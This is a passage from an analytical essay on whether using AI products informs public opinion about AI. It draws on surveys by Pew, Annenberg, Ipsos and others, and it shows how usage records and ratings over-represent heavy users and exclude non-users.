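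This may explain much of what Margalit and Raviv found. A worker whom an algorithm turns down for a $3 job can easily blame a bad algorithm or bad luck. For that experience to change the worker's opinion of algorithms in parole decisions, the worker would have to realise that governments use similar software, that it might make similar mistakes, and that someone could decide not to use it. The expert comments included some of these points. Margalit and Raviv also suggest that people may generalise only to similar decisions, so a worker might object to an algorithm choosing civil servants but not to one choosing where to put street lights.

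It may also explain why the British participants did change their minds about policy. Just after using ChatGPT for office work, they answered questions about losing their jobs, the benefits of AI and government limits on it, one after another. In effect, these questions linked their use of ChatGPT to policy. Outside an experiment, a person who asks ChatGPT to rewrite an email usually has no such prompt to think about policy.

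If Mutz's argument applies to AI, experience and information would work best together. People who have used a chatbot might get more out of a briefing or a newspaper article about AI, because they can relate it to something they have seen. Public deployment would then be useful preparation for public debate, though not a replacement for it. Newspapers, politicians and companies would also have a lot of influence over what people conclude from their own experience. A user who has caught a chatbot in an error might see the error as a reason for regulation after reading one article, and as a reason to wait for the next model after reading another.

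People can also have good reason not to generalise from their experience with AI. Liking a chatbot's recipes is no reason to support letting AI decide who gets parole. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers may have considered what their experience implied about AI more broadly and sensibly decided that one odd decision about a small job was weak evidence. The experiment can't distinguish them from workers who never thought about it.

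### Changed views and better informed ones

Defenders of release can't rely only on evidence that people change their minds after using AI, because people can change their minds for bad reasons. A new view is better informed only if the person has learned something true and relevant and taken it into account. Researchers can test part of this by asking people factual questions before and after they use AI, much as the organisers of the deliberative poll on foreign aid asked participants what share of the American budget went to aid. Most studies of AI use have measured attitudes more thoroughly than knowledge.

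Participants in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment came away with a more realistic idea of what a chatbot can do, but their hopes for AI in society stayed the same. This supports Altman's premise that people learn by using AI, although a study that measured only those hopes would have found no change.

They can also change their minds without learning much. After three office tasks, fewer of the British participants thought AI was a serious threat to humanity. Those who changed their minds may be right, but the tasks gave them no evidence either way. People who worry about this threat mostly worry about much more capable systems, and an AI could be excellent at improving emails and still be dangerous one day. The participants had learned that ChatGPT was useful and seem to have become more relaxed about AI in general.

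Reading doesn't guarantee an informed opinion either. The Mechanical Turk workers became more or less favourable to AI depending on which comments they were randomly assigned. Each group learned something, but seven of every eight comments it read on AI pointed the same way. A worker who had read both sets might have ended up somewhere in between. The organisers of a deliberative poll try to avoid this one-sidedness by providing a balanced briefing and opposing experts, which advertisers have no reason to do.

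A fall in "don't know" answers is also hard to interpret. Isaksen and colleagues value it even when people become more negative, because they regard undecided people as disengaged and a definite opinion as a step towards informed public debate. But many Americans once gave pollsters an opinion on the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which didn't exist. Someone who has used ChatGPT twice may likewise feel more confident about medical AI without knowing any more about it, in which case their earlier "don't know" was the better answer.

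In the month-long ChatGPT trial, people whose feelings the chatbot validated more often were more likely to end up preferring AI for personal conversations. The odds of choosing AI roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. This doesn't show that validation changed their minds, because people who already liked confiding in AI may have given it more feelings to validate. People can also learn from using a chatbot that it is comforting and still not know whether its advice is good.

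*DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to judge whether a change of view is a good one. It had people discuss policy proposals with a chatbot and compared the changes in their views with those in earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals. If views moved in the same direction in both, the chatbot had roughly the same effect as a weekend of balanced discussion. Half of the topics were about how chatbots should behave towards people, so merely using one might have taught participants something relevant. To allow for this, a control group talked to the chatbot about travel instead.

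Researchers could test public deployment by giving people an AI agent without a briefing and checking whether their views moved in the same direction as those of participants in a deliberative poll. If they didn't, it would be hard to tell which group was right, because people who had used an agent in their daily lives might know something that the poll's participants and experts did not.

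## How public opinion moved as use spread

The experiments on using AI followed small groups for minutes or weeks, but pollsters have been asking samples of whole populations the same questions since before ChatGPT came out. In Switzerland, the United States and Britain, people became warier of AI as more of them started using it. But most of the change in the United States came within about eight months of ChatGPT's launch, when few people had tried it. Worry there then stayed level while use more than doubled.

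### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys of 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023. In both surveys, people said how acceptable it would be for AI to make each of seven decisions, and how much of each decision they wanted to leave to a human. The decisions were spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing an illness, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner.

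Averaged over the seven decisions, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share saying that only a human should decide, with no advice from AI, rose from 18.0% to 25.5%. But in 2023 two thirds of the answers still favoured some combination of human and machine.

Differences between some groups also grew. On a five-point scale, acceptance of AI in medical diagnosis hardly changed among university graduates (2.97 to 2.92) but fell from 2.68 to 2.40 among people with the least schooling. Women's acceptance fell more than men's, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The widest split was between language regions. The share of people who wanted only humans to decide about ending a treatment rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers, but only from 28% to 32% among German speakers. Both groups could use the same ChatGPT, so the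 split probably had more to do with what they read and heard about AI. Baumann and colleagues suspect that the media presented AI differently in the two languages, but they did not analyse the coverage.

In 2023, Baumann and colleagues also asked about ChatGPT. About 96% of people had heard of it, 30% had tried it but didn't use it regularly, 15% used it regularly, and 55% had never tried it. If only the people who had tried it had changed their minds, the share of them answering "not acceptable at all" would have had to rise by about 14 points to produce the national change. This is possible, but the researchers did not compare users' answers with non-users'. In the Danish survey on medical AI, users and non-users lost enthusiasm at the same rate. The Swiss also could not have learned from using ChatGPT what it is like when software decides on parole.

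The meaning of "AI" may also have changed. In both surveys, people were told to think of systems already in use, such as Amazon's assistant Alexa, but by 2023 many respondents may have pictured something more powerful.

### Five years of American surveys

Every year since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table shows the answers, from McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), alongside Pew's figures for AI use, from Gottfried and colleagues.

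| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Use of ChatGPT | Use of any chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% | 33% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% | – |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% | 49% |

Pew changed the wording of both questions. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the 2021 question began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew dropped this wording in 2022 and got nearly the same answers, so the change can't explain the jump in 2023. The figures for use are harder to compare. Before 2026, Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one, and in 2026 it asked everyone whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have answered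 yes to the old question and probably no to the new one, so use may have grown by more than the table shows.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the rise in concern to use. Pew's 2022 survey took place within three weeks of ChatGPT's launch. Eight months later concern was 14 points higher, but only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT. If those users had started out as worried as everyone else, the national figure would have risen by only about 11 points even if all of them had become more concerned than excited. Between 2023 and 2026, when use spread widely, concern stayed where it was. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey in 32 countries, describes a similar pattern, with a sudden shift in attitudes between 2022 and 2023 and little movement since.

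Use could still affect opinion even though national concern has stayed level since 2023. In the British experiment with office tasks, using ChatGPT changed some opinions by 5 to 10 percentage points. If use made people 8 points less likely to be mainly concerned, and the effect lasted, national concern would have fallen by about two points as users rose from 18% to 44% of the population. Pew's latest survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so it could easily miss such a change, and a month of bad news could cancel it.

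### Young adults and their elders

The national figure has also stayed level partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. The next table shows the changes since 2024, when Pew also asked whether AI would lead to fewer U.S. jobs over the next 20 years.

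| Age | More concerned than excited, 2024 → 2026 | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 → 2026 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 39% → 55% | 61% → 73% | 66% |
| 30–49 | 47% → 51% | 66% → 74% | 61% |
| 50–64 | 56% → 47% | 69% → 72% | 42% |
| 65+ | 59% → 59% | 58% → 63% | 23% |

Adults under 30 use chatbots most and are also the most pessimistic about AI, but it isn't clear that using it made them pessimistic. Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT use had risen over the previous year in every age group except the youngest, where it was already high. Over roughly the same period, concern rose by eight points among the youngest and fell among people aged 50 to 64, who were still taking up ChatGPT. Use might reassure older people and worry younger ones, who have more of their careers ahead of them, but the surveys can't separate this from other differences between the two groups.

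### Heavy users, light users and non-users

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed Americans twice in 2026 and asked how often they had used AI in the past month. It counts those who used it many times or almost every day as heavy users, and those who used it a few times or less as light users. These are the results from its June and July survey of 1,320 adults, as given in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

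| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's impact on the US to be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect it to be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Think government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Expect AI's impact on jobs to be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect its impact on privacy to be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

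Heavy users of AI are much less gloomy about the country as a whole, even after adjustment for party, age, sex, education, income, race and religion, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Once the centre took use into account, how much people had heard about AI did not predict a less negative view. But heavy users think much the same as people who never use AI about jobs, privacy and data centres, which house the computers that train and run it. Most heavy users also want more regulation, so a company would be wrong to treat heavy use as approval of AI in general.

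The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation, describes an even wider gap. In November 2025, 66% of daily users thought AI would make American society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Daily users also trusted AI's information far more, which NORC took as a sign that familiarity builds confidence. But these differences may reflect a selection effect, like the one among ChatGPT users in Denmark.

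People can also stop using AI because they dislike it. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the share of non-users who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country rose from 46% to 54%, while non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults. Some of the new non-users may have been disappointed users, who could make the group more negative even if none of the original non-users changed their minds.

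### Data centres

Annenberg's surveys are especially useful because the centre interviewed 1,241 people both times. Among these people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose by 12.5 percentage points over about four months, with a margin of error of about 3.5. Their expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed. In the full samples, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61%.

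The share of adults who reported using AI almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. The summer holidays may explain part of this, since daily use dropped most among people under 30. Opposition to data centres rose by 11 or 12 points among non-users, light users and heavy users alike, and how much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they opposed data centres in the summer. Opposition rose most among people over 65, the age group that uses AI least, from 41% to 57%.

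*Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reports that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre, so few of them can have learned from living beside one. But data centres had become a public issue. There were protests in dozens of states, and New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), a protester in Philadelphia mentions electricity prices, water, the climate and surveillance.

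Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First thinks that water and energy only partly explain the opposition to data centers. In ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), he describes the opposition as "reflecting growing concern about AI in general". Annenberg's repeat interviews count against "growing", at least for these months, because the same people's general view of AI did not get worse. They may be directing an existing worry at data centers, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast can object to a building at a planning meeting but can't vote on the next model.

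The level of opposition depends heavily on the question. In early March, while Annenberg's spring survey was under way, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centres in their area, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side, whereas 30% of Annenberg's respondents chose "neither". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, found a similar effect in five surveys about AI in general. Many people chose a middle answer when they could, but more were negative than positive in all five.

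### News, jobs and politics

Apart from people's own use of AI, the most obvious explanation for the jump in 2023 is news coverage. In Switzerland, the share of news articles that mentioned AI tripled between the two surveys. The experiment on Mechanical Turk also showed that reading a few comments about AI can change people's opinions for at least several days. And some worries are very unlikely to have come from everyday use of a chatbot. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found, for example, that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

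But the amount of news does not explain the American figures very well. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33% while concern rose by 14 points, then reached 48% while concern stayed level. People who have heard a lot are also about as likely as those who have heard a little to expect AI to harm society (39% and 41%). The tone of the coverage may matter more than the amount, or early stories may have made an impression that later ones only confirmed.

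Fear of job losses seems to explain rising concern about AI best among the young. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points, and the share who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 16. People aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, but they grew less concerned overall. Young people may worry more about the labour market than about their present jobs, since only 29% of them told Annenberg in the spring that they worried about losing work or hours to AI. This worry varied little with use, with 31% of heavy users and 26% of non-users fearing for their own jobs.

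Party politics has changed who is worried about AI. Republicans were the more concerned party from 2021, but the two parties were level by June 2025, at 50% and 51%, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). A year later, Roser reports, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. Differences in chatbot use cannot easily explain the reversal, since 50% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans use chatbots. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during this period. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans who felt this way fell by nine. If people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it, some of their worry is about the government. But these shifts mostly cancelled out in the national total,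 and they came too late to explain the change in 2023.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of use, because the systems improved and the news, the labour market and the government all changed over the same years.

### More favourable countries

People outside the United States are often more positive about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half in the United States (Jungco, *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*, 2025). Ipsos found that 70% of Malaysians thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and the figure for China was higher (Malay Mail, 2026). The British figure was 38%, down from 46% in 2023 (Ipsos, *The British reserve*, 2026).

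Malaysians have practical reasons to be pleased with AI. 82% said it had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with an average of 62% across the countries surveyed. But they were less sure that it would improve the job market or the economy, so they too seem to distinguish their own experience from AI's wider effects.

The international trend is less clear than the differences between countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people across the countries in Ipsos's surveys who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said AI made them nervous also rose slightly. These averages are hard to compare because the set of countries has changed over time. Ipsos (2026) found that in 17 of the 28 countries it surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people had become less likely to see more benefits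 than drawbacks.

People can be optimistic about AI products and still want AI regulated. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, although when people had to choose between safety and innovation, those in China and India put less weight on safety than those in the other countries.

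### Whether growing worry is a form of learning

A defender of release can answer that a more worried public may be a better informed one. Altman wrote in 2023 that people should experience the downsides of AI as well as the benefits, so if they have, some worry is to be expected. A fifth of American adults under 30 say that chatbots hurt their creativity, nearly as many as the quarter who say that chatbots help it. They probably learned this from use. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to support regulating it, and expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects.

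Other evidence doesn't fit this answer well. Most American chatbot users (61%) say chatbots make them more productive, and only 9% say the opposite, so their worries about society mostly go beyond their own experience. In the United States, graduates use AI much more than people with less schooling. If the same was true in Switzerland, the Swiss who used AI most changed their opinions least. In America, the largest rise in concern came before most people had any experience to learn from.

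A defender of public deployment could reply that even people who never used ChatGPT learned from it, because its release put AI on the front pages. That may well be true, and it would support the claim that release got the public to pay attention to AI. But it would also count against the claim that people can't learn from descriptions, since most of the Americans and Swiss who grew warier in 2023 probably had little else to learn from.

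The evidence that worry comes from experience would be stronger if people who started using AI grew more worried than similar people who didn't. Their worries should also become more accurate. For example, new users might worry more about mistakes that chatbots state confidently and less about faults that chatbots no longer have. If they were still concerned after a balanced briefing, it would be harder to dismiss their concern as a reaction to a brief run of bad experiences.

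Annenberg's repeat interviews could provide a first test because they recorded both use and opinions each time. The centre could compare people who took up AI between the surveys with those who still had not. Four months is short and the number of non-users grew, so the centre would probably need several more rounds to find enough new users. It would also have to add factual questions about AI, since the current ones cover only how much people hear about and use AI, and what they expect and prefer.

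## Whose preferences the data from AI products contain

Pew and Annenberg deliberately interview people who have never used a chatbot. AI companies can read those polls, but their own usage data and user feedback cover only people who have become customers, and some customers account for far more of that data than others. How much this misleads a company depends on what it wants to know.

### People who never use a chatbot

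Gottfried and colleagues found that 51% of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026. Roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over were non-users, compared with about a third of those under 30. The share was 59% among adults in lower-income families and 34% among those in upper-income families.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
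| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

A company that studied only its users' complaints would probably underestimate how many people object to the way it handles personal information, because many of those who object most have never signed up. Lack of interest is harder to interpret, because a person may have considered using a chatbot and decided against it, or may never have been shown anything useful to do with one.

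Only 5% of non-users thought it very or extremely likely that they would use a chatbot within a year, while 16% thought it somewhat likely and 40% said it was not at all likely. Even if everyone in the first two groups started, about 40% of American adults would still be non-users. But these predictions can be wrong. ChatGPT use had risen by about ten percentage points in the year before the survey, and some of the new users had probably not planned to start.

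Some people who don't use chatbots are prevented from using them. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) reports a survey, conducted between November 2023 and January 2024, of Danish workers in 11 occupations where ChatGPT could save time. Half had used it, ranging from 79% of software developers to 34% of financial advisers. Women were 20 percentage points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation, and the gap remained when the researchers compared colleagues in the same workplace. Workers named restrictions on use and a need for training as the main obstacles, and few mentioned a fear of becoming dependent or redundant. Use has spread a long way since then, but OpenAI's data still can't distinguish a financial adviser whose bank bans ChatGPT from one who avoids it out of dislike, because neither appears in the data.

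Estimates of how many people are missing depend on what the survey asks. NORC found that 38% of Americans never used AI in their personal lives in November 2025, and Annenberg counted only 21% as non-users in the summer of 2026. Pew asked about chatbots, whereas NORC and Annenberg asked about AI, which can include other tools, such as the AI summaries above search results that 60% of Americans read. Someone who reads these summaries and never opens a chatbot leaves a record with the search company but not with OpenAI.

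Each company's data also cover only its own customers. In Pew's survey, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT, 24% used Google's Gemini, 17% used Microsoft's Copilot and 6% used Claude. So OpenAI's chatbot records leave out more than half of adults, and Anthropic's leave out about 94%.

### Light users and heavy users

Chatbot users vary widely in how often they use them. A third of American users open one several times a day or almost constantly, while 31% do so less than several times a week. If the most frequent users have three sessions a day, "several times a week" means four sessions, and the least frequent users have one session a week, then the most frequent users, who make up 16% of American adults, would account for about three quarters of all sessions. The least frequent users, who make up 15% of adults, would account for about 3%.

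A group can therefore be well represented among users and still be under-represented in the records. About as many American women as men use chatbots (47% and 50%), but 27% of men use them daily, compared with 20% of women. The balance may be different worldwide, since people with typically feminine names now account for most ChatGPT use, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). OpenAI doesn't ask users for their gender, so it guesses from first names and leaves out people whose names don't fit either category.

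Groups that use AI more can also view it more favourably. Roughly half of Asian Americans use chatbots daily, compared with about a quarter or less of Hispanic, Black and White Americans. They are also the only one of these groups in which more people expect AI to affect them well (41%) than badly (20%). Counting messages therefore gives extra weight to their more favourable views, even if nobody at the company intends this.

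The records also overrepresent people who keep using a product. OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. By autumn, someone who joined ChatGPT in spring could be contributing one and a half times as many messages as a newcomer, while someone who tried it in spring and gave up would be contributing none.

### Countries, languages and occupations

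Americans and English speakers make up a smaller share of ChatGPT's users than they used to. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. In relative terms, use had grown fastest in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries.

Relative growth can hide a widening gap, though. If use rises from 1 to 5 people per 100 in a poor country and from 20 to 40 in a rich one, it grows fivefold in the poor country and only doubles in the rich one, but the gap widens from 19 people per 100 to 35. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking countries by messages per person. Haiti rose nine places in a quarter, but only to 82nd, and Tanzania rose six places to 96th. Even these ranks don't show how many more messages a person in Austria (11th) sends than a person in Haiti.

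In September 2025, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of that population, Canada's 2.9 times, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use per person was generally higher in richer countries. Claude's records therefore contained about 17 times as much use per working-age person from Singapore as from India. India has so many people that it still ranked second to the United States in total use, and a ranking by total use would make Indians look well represented.

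Young people also account for much of the data. In the original study of ChatGPT use, nearly half of all messages came from users aged 18 to 25, according to United Nations University. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports, however, that people over 35 sent a growing share of messages in almost every country, and that their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. These figures cover only users who have told OpenAI their age.

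Office workers and graduates leave far more records of using AI at work than other people do. In NORC's survey, 74% of American graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, compared with 38% of people with no education beyond high school. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji and colleagues, also found that work use was more common among educated people in highly paid professions. Claude's users are even less typical. People in computing and mathematical jobs make up about 4% of American employment but account for roughly 30% of Claude use, while few users are drivers, kitchen staff or building workers. If Anthropic used its records to find out what workers want from AI, programmers would be heavily overrepresented.

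### Privacy settings, contracts and ratings

OpenAI may train its models on individual users' conversations unless they opt out or use a temporary chat, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It trains on data from its business products only if the customer opts in. OpenAI's public usage figures also exclude people who have opted out of training and users who say they are under 18 (OpenAI, 2026).

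People who opt out of having their conversations used for training presumably care more about privacy than people who don't. If so, a model trained on the remaining conversations may be a little too careless with personal information. OpenAI doesn't say how many people opt out, so outsiders can't tell whether this matters much.

Individuals often have no say in the business products they use. An employee who uses ChatGPT through her firm's account is covered by the firm's contract. When a hospital builds an appointments assistant on OpenAI's models, the hospital is the customer, and a patient who finds the assistant frustrating depends on the hospital to tell OpenAI. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes organisations' accounts and the coding agent Codex, and warns that its figures therefore probably understate business and technical use. OpenAI publishes separate figures for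 organisations, but counting a firm's messages doesn't show whether its staff wanted the tool.

Ratings narrow the group again, because most people can read an answer and move on without rating it. OpenAI's explanation gives no figure for how many users rate answers, but differences in who rates them can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people receive similar answers and 900 are satisfied. If one in 100 satisfied people gives a thumbs up and one in ten dissatisfied people gives a thumbs down, the company receives nine favourable ratings and ten unfavourable ones. Most of its feedback is then negative, although 90% of users were satisfied. The company could correct for this by asking a random selection of users to rate their answers, provided most of them agreed.

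Rating an answer can also override a user's choice to opt out of training. If the user presses thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Privacy-minded users who know this have a reason not to rate answers, and those who don't know it may share more than they meant to.

### What happens when messages count instead of people

In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed non-users, light users and heavy users with the same questions, so its results can show how much all this might matter. Non-users were 21% of adults, light users 45% and heavy users 34%. If a heavy user sends 20 times as many messages as a light user, then for every 45 messages from light users there are 34 × 20 = 680 from heavy users and none from non-users. Heavy users, about a third of adults, would then send 94% of the messages.

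Among heavy users, 29% expect AI to have a positive impact on the country, compared with 14% of light users. If a company could tell each sender's opinion of AI from every message, the share of messages from people who expect a positive impact would be (45 × 14% + 680 × 29%) ÷ 725, or about 28%, compared with 18% of all adults. By the same calculation, 30% of messages would come from people who expect a negative impact, compared with 39% of all adults. The company would see an almost even split, although pessimists outnumber optimists by more than two to one among all adults.

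The table repeats the calculation for other questions. The middle column leaves out non-users but counts every user equally.

| View | Every adult counts equally | Every user counts equally | Every message counts equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be positive | 18% | 20% | 28% |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| AI's impact on education will be positive | 29% | 32% | 43% |
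| AI's impact on education will be negative | 40% | 37% | 32% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 67% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 61% | 60% | 60% |

In this example, counting messages instead of people distorts the figures more than leaving out non-users does. The assumption about heavy users matters less than it might seem. If they send only five times as many messages as light users, the figures for AI's impact on the country are 26% positive and 31% negative.

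The size of the bias depends on the question. Counting messages instead of people raises heavy users' share from 34% to 94%, so each result moves by about 0.6 of the gap between heavy users and everyone else. On whether AI will be good for the country, the gap is about 17 points and the result moves by ten. On regulation, the gap is about seven points and the result moves by between four and five. On education, the shift reverses the majority view among people who take a side, so a company relying on its messages would conclude that more people expect AI to help education than to harm it, when in fact more expect harm. The company could not tell from its own records which results to trust, because it would need non-users' answers for comparison.

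Giving heavy users more weight can be reasonable when deciding how a product should behave. Someone who uses a chatbot all day has more at stake in the length of its answers than someone who has never opened it. Even then, a company that follows its heaviest users may make the product worse for beginners, or never fix what keeps other people away. It is harder to see why sending more messages should give a person more influence over decisions about AI in schools or the pace of AI development.

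### People affected by AI who are not its customers

Some of the people with the most at stake never appear in the records, or appear only because a user writes about them. When an employer asks a chatbot to rank 50 job applicants, the record shows that the employer was satisfied. It may contain all 50 names without showing whether any of the applicants wanted a chatbot to judge them.

Children are another example. OpenAI's usage figures exclude users who say they are under 18, for good reasons, but many adults worry about AI's effect on children. In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of adults expected AI to make children less safe online. This concern was more common among non-users (66%) than among heavy users (55%), the people a company has the most data about.

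AI can also affect customers in ways that usage records don't show. Anthropic interviewed a technical support specialist who had lost a job because the employer wanted to replace them with an AI system. If someone in that position turns to Claude for help with job applications, Anthropic's records will show an increase in use, but the company would have to ask the person to learn the cause.

### Interviews with large numbers of users

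Companies have started to ask users directly what they want from AI. In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer about how they used AI, what they hoped for and what they feared. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes the results of these interviews, which covered 159 countries and 70 languages. Unlike ratings, interviews can cover where AI should be used and how fast it should develop, and they can record mixed feelings. A lawyer in Israel, for example, valued AI for reviewing contracts but feared losing the ability to read them unaided. Usage records alone would suggest that the lawyer was satisfied. Anthropic found such tensions within individuals more often than it found separate camps of optimists and pessimists.

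A random sample of 81,000 people would have a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for Pew's survey of 5,119. But this margin covers only chance variation in who is sampled, not the differences between Claude users and everyone else, or between people who accept an invitation to chat with an AI interviewer and people who ignore it. Interviewing another 81,000 users in the same way would reduce the margin but not those differences. Pew's much smaller survey is a better guide to what Americans in general think.

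Anthropic followed up with a survey in April 2026 and said that the results don't represent the general population (Anthropic, 2026). The company approached a random sample of Claude users, linked their answers to their usage and dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions over about three weeks. Of the approximately 9,700 people left, only 12% were women. Managers made up 23% of the sample, compared with 7% of American employment.

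Dropping infrequent users made the usage measures more reliable, but it may also have made the sample more optimistic. In the survey, people who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were also the most hopeful about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding work. Anthropic could not rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more. Even so, more than a third of respondents put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job within a year above 60%. When asked what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, over half wanted to work with AI on something meaningful, and about a third wanted its gains to be widely shared. Anthropic could not have learned these preferences from a count of sessions, but they still come from people who had already chosen Claude and used it often.

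### Datasets that record who the raters are

Academic researchers have tried to improve user feedback in a different way, by recording who gives it. PRISM, the dataset that Chen and colleagues reanalysed, links each person's ratings to a profile, including age, gender and country. It also includes samples chosen to match the populations of Britain and the United States. A company can learn from anonymous ratings that 60% of raters prefer an answer, but not that, say, most older raters dislike it. Researchers can use PRISM to look for such disagreements and decide openly how much weight to give each group.

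Ratings linked to information about the rater also have limits. PRISM has enough raters to compare men with women, but not to study older women in one small country. Its raters were also paid to take part and rated chatbots from 2023, so their choices may differ from those of ordinary users of today's systems. A separate problem is that no amount of information about a rater can settle whether a rating reflects what is good for that person.

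Researchers who want newer data from ordinary users still depend on the companies. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of companies hold most data on real use, and that the public datasets lean towards casual use. Anthropic therefore let three outside research groups design their own studies of Claude's usage data. Anthropic collected the data, and the groups analysed it independently. This gives outsiders some choice over the questions, but not over whose conversations are in the data.

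### What reweighting cannot fix

If a sample has too few people of some kind, an analyst can count each of them more than once. In Anthropic's survey of 9,700 users, counting each woman about four times and each man a little over half a time would make the sample half female. The results would be less precise, however, because half the total would come from relatively few women. For questions where men's and women's answers vary about equally, the results would be only about as precise as those from 4,100 evenly weighted people, which is still plenty for most purposes.

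A more serious problem is that the women in the sample are regular Claude users, and counting each of them four times doesn't make them resemble women who avoid it. Reweighting works only if the people in the sample think like the missing people with the same measured traits. Annenberg's results suggest they often don't. Non-users were almost twice as likely as heavy users to expect AI's impact on the country to be negative. Age doesn't explain this, because people aged 65 and over were the most likely to be non-users and the least likely to expect a negative impact. A company that weighted its heavy users to match the census on age would probably still get an answer that was too optimistic.

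Reweighting also can't help when a group is missing entirely, because the data include no one from that group to weight. And ratings of chatbot replies don't measure whether people want chatbots in courtrooms, however the ratings are weighted.

The better remedy is to choose people before looking at whether they use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard drew Danish workers from official registers, so their survey included people who had never tried ChatGPT. Only 29% responded, but the registers let the researchers compare respondents with the rest of the population. They also offered larger prizes to some workers at random. More of these workers responded, and their answers did not differ systematically from the others', which suggests that reluctance to take part had not distorted the results much. An AI company could similarly draw a random sample of adults, ask all of them what they want, and then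 ask the chatbot users among them for permission to study their records.

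## Whether what people use shows what they want

Even if everyone used AI and a company could study every conversation, counting each person once, the company might not learn what people want. People sometimes approve of an answer and regret it later, they may use a product only because everyone else does, and a chatbot can change the preferences that the company is trying to measure.

### Why behaviour counts as evidence

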